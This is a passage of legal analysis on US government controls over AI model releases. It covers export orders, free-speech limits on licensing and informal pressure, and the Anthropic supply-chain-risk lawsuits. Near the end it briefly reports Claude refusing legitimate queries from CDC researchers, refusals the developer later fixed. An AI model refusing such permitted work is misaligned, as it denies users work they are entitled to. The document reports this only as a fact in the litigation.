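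Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026), so the lawsuit produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. The case showed that an order against a developer can hurt a company that has no part in the negotiations, and that such a company may be willing to sue when the developer is not.

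### Congress asks about the legal basis

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked him twelve questions, including whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked what evidence pointed to military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce would turn the policy into a general rule. They requested answers by 26 June, but it is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

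According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, said at the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the process for licence applications, which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review. That is a reasonable account of section 744.22, which leaves the notice to BIS. But it does not answer the question about section 4817, which Commerce also cited and which requires several agencies to take part in identifying the technology.

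Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary review framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. His answer suggests that BIS saw the June order as useful beyond Fable 5. Even an untested power can influence release decisions if companies believe officials will use it again.

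### The H5N1 manuscript

The Netherlands had used export controls in a dispute over dangerous research 14 years earlier. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence under the European Union's regulation on dual-use items to send the manuscript abroad. Fouchier objected but applied. He received the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

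Fouchier's employer then challenged the requirement in court. The EU regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a district court ruled that neither exemption applied. It found that the research had a practical aim and that Fouchier had combined known methods in a new way to produce new results. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding whether the government had been right. Because Fouchier had received his licence, his employer no longer had a sufficient legal interest in the dispute.

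Fouchier's manuscript was a much easier case for export law than Fable 5, because it contained the technical information itself and he wanted to send it to another country. The dispute was therefore about exemptions. American rules would have been more lenient, because section 734.7 protects manuscripts that researchers submit to journals. A developer that publishes a paper on its model could use the same protection for the paper, but not for the unpublished weights.

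The Dutch government granted the licence and Commerce withdrew its order, and neither case left a binding decision on how far the law reached. Governments can thus use export controls to influence a publication or release, then avoid a final ruling by giving permission before the courts finish.

### Other federal statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president broader powers over transactions with foreigners. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury has already used this law to ban the supply of some cloud-based services to Russia, so it fits a hosted model better than the rule on deemed exports does.

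But IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using his emergency powers to regulate their export, directly or indirectly, with exceptions for some security controls and for espionage. Much of what a model produces is text, so a ban on access could conflict with this exemption. The argument for exemption would be weaker for working attack software than for a legal brief. IEEPA also gives the government no clear power to stop Americans from using an American model when the transaction involves no foreign interest.

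Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on communications technology, would not help much because it mainly concerns technology that foreign adversaries supply to the United States. Fable 5 was an American product going abroad.

The Arms Export Control Act might be a stronger tool. Under 22 U.S.C. 2778, the president decides which items are "defense articles", and courts cannot review a designation. Section 4817 of the export-control statute expressly preserves this power. The president must use it to further world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States, a standard that gives him wide discretion. If the State Department listed a model as a defense article, the developer would need permission for many kinds of work with foreign staff and customers. But the act governs imports and exports, so it would not be a general licensing law for releases within the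 United States.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president intervene in the domestic economy to promote national defence. He can make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities. An official might try to present a ban on a dangerous model as an allocation of computing services. But under 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. A model that millions of people can use at once is not scarce in any ordinary sense, and the government would be trying to keep it from customers instead of securing a supply for itself.

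The act's power to collect information is easier to apply to AI. President Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could try to revive the reporting requirement. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model before its release, but they would need another law to block the release.

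## Free speech and informal pressure as limits on the state

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It overrides ordinary legislation, so even a clear statute would not make every order against an AI model lawful. If a model or its answers count as speech, a developer might defeat an order that Congress had authorised. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on statutory arguments, which courts are reluctant to hear in export cases.

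### Prior restraint and licensing

A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression before it takes place, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust such orders because the public never sees what an official has suppressed and so cannot judge whether the official was right. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law under which judges could shut a newspaper as a public nuisance. The Court allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

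The government would struggle to meet Stewart's standard with a frontier model. A model that can find software flaws does damage only if somebody gets past its safeguards and uses it for an attack, and officials rarely know in advance who that will be.

Licensing laws restrain everyone they cover, so courts insist on safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor bears the burden of proof in court, and that the judge must decide promptly. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for granting march permits. Without them, officials could refuse speakers they disliked and give public order as the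 reason.

The rules are looser if a permit does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in parks without meeting all of the procedural requirements from *Freedman*, although the city still needed adequate standards and effective judicial review. The government would probably argue that an AI licensing law covers a capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, regardless of the model's opinions. A developer could reply that much of this capability consists of giving users information.

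Commerce's June order on Fable 5 would be hard to defend under either rule, assuming the First Amendment applied. The department published no standard and set no end date, and Congress had largely barred court challenges to export decisions. Anthropic's draft bill comes much closer to satisfying *Freedman*, because officials would have to persuade a federal court before suspending a model. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress would lose little by following this advice, and a court would be less likely to strike down the whole scheme.

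### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever works it out, and lets the government ask a court to block its disclosure.

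In *United States v. The Progressive*, the trial judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publishing an article because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were mostly historical, and noted that a statute specifically authorised an injunction here. He also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without knowing the technical details.

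The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while an appeal was pending, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so Warren's opinion does not bind other judges.

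United States v. Progressive (1979), which concerned a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, is still the closest American precedent for an order that stops someone from publishing dangerous technical knowledge. The government could use it to argue that the First Amendment allows such orders if the possible harm is grave enough. However, Congress has passed no law that makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. A newspaper also published a letter by Charles Hansen containing similar information while the case was pending, which shows how quickly an injunction loses its purpose once other people can work out the same information, as often happens in AI.

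### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to work one out.

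In its February 1981 report, the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA for review. The agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements. Authors would remain free to publish even if the agency objected. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would harm research.

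Because of this freedom, the rules on prior restraint did not apply to the scheme. An author who heard nothing from the NSA could publish anyway, whereas a customer waiting for clearance during the 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 apparently could not use the model. But a voluntary review has limited power to keep a secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but John Gilmore, a civil liberties campaigner, got a copy and posted it online.

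### From encryption to 3D-printed guns

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and planned to publish it with a paper on the method. At the time, the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Bernstein first had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence, according to the news outlet SAN. The State Department refused him a licence, and he sued.

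A trial judge ruled that the paper and the program's source code, its human-readable text, were both speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed about the source code, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other precisely. It expressed no opinion on object code. The panel also found that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials had no clear criteria, an application could wait indefinitely once they referred it to the president, and courts could not review a refusal.

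*Bernstein* is not binding today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, while SAN reports that the case ended years later on a technicality. Other courts have continued to cite the opinion for its reasoning.

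In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, had challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. It left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than it needs to. *Junger* remains binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

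This protection can be weak. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when programmers use them to communicate, but it upheld an injunction against him because the copyright law was aimed at what the program could do. *Corley* is still good law in the Second Circuit. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to the same law and also refused to block it.

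The Third Circuit was more sceptical in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to residents who are not licensed manufacturers. Writing for the court, Krause (2026) held that code can be speech but that judges may not assume it is. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She added that a law against distributing ransomware is not unconstitutional merely because ransomware is written in code.

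Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain how people used its files to express anything, and it had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting free speech protection for code, because it confirmed that some code qualifies. However, a company now has to do more to prove that its own code qualifies.

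The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take it. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the appeals courts disagree about when a program's function matters. In the Sixth Circuit, a judge first accepts that code is speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the restriction is justified. In the Third Circuit, a judge does not reach the question of justification if the program is purely functional. Edwards reported on 25 September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026), that the Supreme Court had told New Jersey to respond, which does not mean that the Court will hear the case.

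### Downloadable weights

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A developer that publishes them could argue that a file of weights does nothing by itself. A user needs other software, a computer and a question to get an answer out of it. Defense Distributed makes the same point about its gun files, which it calls "mere information stores". Researchers also share weights so that others can examine how a model works, test it or adapt it. Under *Junger*'s broad reasoning, this exchange among specialists might be enough for the First Amendment to cover weights.

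Rozenshtein disagrees. He argues that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but that even a skilled engineer cannot understand a model's billions of weights by reading them. People can learn about a model by studying its weights, but they can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart, and that does not make selling padlocks speech. The padlock comparison comes from law professor Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*. Rozenshtein also rejects the argument that weights are a kind of scientific data, on the grounds that people mainly use them to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

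He allows for two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model at all, just as the government could not justify banning a video game on the ground that nobody reads its object code. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

Under current case law, Rozenshtein's argument seems the better one for a company that publishes weights mainly so that others can run the model. It is weaker for a university group that publishes a small model with a paper so that colleagues can study it. Under the Third Circuit's test, courts could treat two identical files differently because people use them differently. That would complicate a licensing law, since anyone who can download a file for study can also use it for an attack.

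Even a developer that convinced a judge that its weights were speech could still lose, as Corley did. The government would argue that its only concern was what the model can do, and that it had to act before release because nobody can recall the copies afterward. It would still need to show that a narrower restriction would not work. A ban on one highly capable model, imposed after serious testing, would be easier to defend than a ban on all open models above a certain size.

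### A hosted service

The dispute over whether weights are speech matters less for a hosted service, because customers never receive the weights. An order against the service affects the developer's business and the customers' ability to ask questions and get answers.

The most relevant recent ruling is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because China might otherwise collect data on some 170 million American users. Officials could cite the ruling to defend an order against a hosted model, since the Court let the government shut down a popular forum for speech on security grounds. But Congress had passed a specific law after years of official concern,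 whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic rested on a general statute and he gave no details of the danger.

The government might argue that an order against a service needs no First Amendment review. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, reasoning that the law targeted prostitution and had nothing to do with books. An order to suspend a model that people use for break-ins looks similar. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the offences at the bookshop did not involve reading, while the danger from a chatbot often comes from the answers it writes.

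An order limited to foreigners abroad would be the easiest to defend. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the United States do have these rights, and Commerce's order on Fable 5 covered those who were not permanent residents. Americans who lost access because Anthropic could not tell which customers the order covered would also have had a First Amendment argument, although the government would have blamed the company for the wider shutdown.

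### A model's outputs

The first court to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to hold that it did at such an early stage. The case then settled without a definitive answer (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

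Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many AI outputs. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion from two lines of cases. In the first, the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information, which belongs to the reader and so does not require a human author. The second concerns editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive, and Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, compares Claude's behaviour to the wedding websites that the Court protected as a designer's own speech in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its Claude models and trains them to follow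 it, so their behaviour might also count as the company's expression.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) rejects both arguments. It argues that speech in the legal sense requires an intention to communicate, which a model lacks, and that if there is no speech, users have no right to receive it. A company cannot easily answer this objection by pointing to its own intentions, because it does not know what its model will write in reply to a particular question. In *Moody*, the Court left open how it would treat algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour.

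The right to receive information seems the more promising basis for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court decided that citizens have a constitutional right to receive a foreign government's propaganda, and it would be strange if they had no right to read a computer's answer about tax law. The right would have limits, however. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Working code for an attack on a named hospital's computers would be unlikely to get more protection than that manual.

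The government is therefore on firmer ground if it targets a narrow class of answers, such as ready-made attack code, than if it suspends a model altogether. Suspension also cuts off millions of harmless answers, and a judge who considered those protected would ask why filters were not enough. Courts may settle the status of outputs in damages suits before any such order reaches them. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?*

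### Published research

A company's papers have the strongest claim to free speech protection of anything it releases. A paper that explains how to train or attack a model is written expression, even if a court finds that model weights are not speech. Even Rozenshtein, who denies that weights are speech, distinguishes them from the academic research and source code behind them.

An order to stop publication would probably be a classic prior restraint. The main authority on the government's side, *The Progressive*, depended on a statute for nuclear secrets. If a paper revealed how to break encryption used by hospitals and banks, officials might come close to showing the immediate damage that Stewart had in mind. But they would be more likely to ask for a delay, as the NSA did with cryptographers. Government employees and contractors who have signed secrecy agreements have much weaker rights,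 so an AI company should read the terms before it accepts classified information from a testing agency.

### Requests and veiled threats

Officials can criticise a release and ask a company to delay it, but they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found that a Rhode Island commission had run a system of informal censorship. The commission, set up to protect young people from unsuitable books, could not ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution and passed the lists to the police. One distributor stopped supplying the listed books whenever he received a notice, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The Court was not persuaded that he had been free to ignore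 the notices, because people do not take hints of prosecution from public officials lightly.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court restated the test. An official breaks the First Amendment through conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the association's claim to go ahead. They considered four factors, none of which is decisive alone:

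- the official's choice of words and tone
- the official's power over the person addressed
- whether that person took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

Despite the association's victory, a lower court held in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to get a court to rule on whether informal pressure was lawful. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed their request for an order against the officials because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' messages and the removal of their own posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such material and had started doing so before some of the contacts. The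 plaintiffs also had not shown that the officials were likely to cause them similar harm in future.

### The test applied to GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce's order had led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Two of the four *Vullo* factors favour the government, because the White House and OpenAI both called this a request and there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned a penalty.

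The other two are less favorable to it. The White House offices that made the request had no power to block a model, but SAN reports that Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' approval before even a limited launch. Altman could reasonably have concluded that refusing might bring a similar letter, even if nobody said so. It is less clear how he took the message. He told his staff that this was not how he wanted to work in the long term, which suggests reluctance but not necessarily fear.

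If OpenAI had sued and alleged these facts, a judge might well have let the case proceed. To win, OpenAI would have needed evidence of what officials said in private. The government would have argued that Lutnick was entitled to mention a legal power he believed he had. That defence would be stronger if the export statute covers remote use of a model, which no court has decided.

OpenAI would also have had to show that the officials were targeting speech, because *Vullo* concerns threats against speech. Officials could say that they were worried about hacking and did not care what else GPT-5.6 wrote. If a court decided that releasing a model is not speech, even an explicit threat would not violate the First Amendment. OpenAI could then argue only that the officials had exceeded their authority, which is hard to prove when they have only made a request.

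### Why the company may never sue

A company that complies with a government request usually has little to gain from suing. GPT-5.6 reached the public after thirteen days, long before a court could have decided anything important. OpenAI would also have struggled to get compensation. A federal statute lets people sue state officials, such as Vullo, for damages, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to create a damages remedy against them for retaliation against speech. A company can ask a court to prohibit future pressure, but under *Murthy* it must show that more pressure is likely.

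The company may also have damaged its own case by telling the public that it cooperated willingly, as it probably will have done to keep good relations with the government. The government's lawyers would cite such statements against it, though a judge does not have to accept them. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a sheriff had pressed credit card companies to stop serving a classified advertising website. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but the appeals court found coercion anyway. However, the website had brought that case, not the company that denied being threatened.

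A developer will deal with the same officials again when it wants to release its next model, and it may also want government contracts or hope to avoid an export order. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but only after it had been formally penalized by being designated a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had more reason to avoid a fight because it could still lose its freedom to release GPT-5.6.

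Customers can sometimes sue instead. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued after their distributor gave in to official pressure. But under *Murthy*, a customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have to prove that officials caused the exclusion, which would be hard because OpenAI had its own safety reasons to start with a small group. Legion LegalTech could more easily challenge the Fable 5 order because it could point to a written directive, but it did not invoke the First Amendment. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, it did invoke the statutory exemption for informational materials, which protects similar interests, but dropped the suit before the court could rule on the exemption.

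When the government acts through an informal request, a customer may not know whom to sue. The government has refused to release its emails telling companies which partners it had cleared, so a business that had to wait cannot tell whether officials or OpenAI left it off the list.

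## Government pressure to loosen a developer's restrictions

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to change these terms of release, and the government moved to exclude it from federal work. The company sued, unlike in the Fable 5 dispute three months later, and two federal courts have issued final judgments that partly conflict.

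### The two refused uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly uncontested facts, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed even offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

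These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would offer Americans little protection. Only Congress or the courts could resolve that objection. He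 objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, a problem that better models might one day solve.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted department-wide policy.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use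 the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access to Claude within hours.

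Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### What an official must find

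Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. Congress enacted the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared attackers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as systems used for intelligence or to command forces. To do so, he must find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

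Before he excludes anyone, he must do the following:

- consult procurement officials, who under the department's regulations need a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
- notify committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered

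Section 3252 does not require him to warn the supplier first. Lin thought Congress had probably left out such a requirement because it had foreign saboteurs in mind, who generally have no right to due process.

The second statute is 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It defines the risk more broadly, covering "any person" who might sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth made the required findings on 3 March that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, that its removal was necessary, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but Anthropic got neither after Hegseth declared that an urgent national security interest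 required immediate action.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California it challenged the designation under section 3252 and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. It challenged the FASCSA designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her until she could decide the case, but she left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during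 an armed conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under one statute while an injunction stopped it from doing so under the other.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favor. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

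### Statutory authority

Michael argued in his assessment that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. In her reading, the statute concerns covert sabotage, and a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not an adversary. If it were, the Secretary could use the label against any contractor he found difficult.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model after the Pentagon deploys it. The government did not contest this, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it.

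She also found procedural failures. Michael had written the assessment that the regulations assign to the intelligence under secretary, and Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. The supposed factual basis was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the result, which suggested to her that officials had written it to justify a decision already made. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

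The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a different statute, FASCSA. Katsas held that FASCSA is concerned with what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive, and that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. Henderson's dissent read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

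The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had supposedly objected that a potential military operation would break its terms. Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals. The supposed objection involved an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

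Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could affect many suppliers besides Anthropic, because developers commonly train models to refuse some requests. An official would still have to find that the risk was significant and the exclusion necessary, but this requirement gives suppliers limited protection if courts defer to such findings this readily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

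A better argument for the majority's result is that even an honest supplier's product can fail at a critical moment and endanger soldiers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But these concerns apply to AI models in general, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

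### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment claim did not depend on the wording of either statute. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

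Lin found for Anthropic on every point. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted tighter restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concerns. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and the orders came a day after Amodei's statement.

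The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the FASCSA order and Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, and believed the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order.

The two rulings are partly compatible, because Lin was also judging the social media posts and the ban on all business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion. Officials could have had a proper reason for the exclusion and still have meant the posts and the wider ban to punish Anthropic. But Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that his motives for them were very different.

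### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain interests. Damage to Anthropic's reputation would not have been enough by itself to trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal contracts. Lin held that these two harms together entitled it to notice and a chance to reply, and that the government had shown no emergency that would justify withholding them. With notice, Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to deployed models, which might have made a difference.

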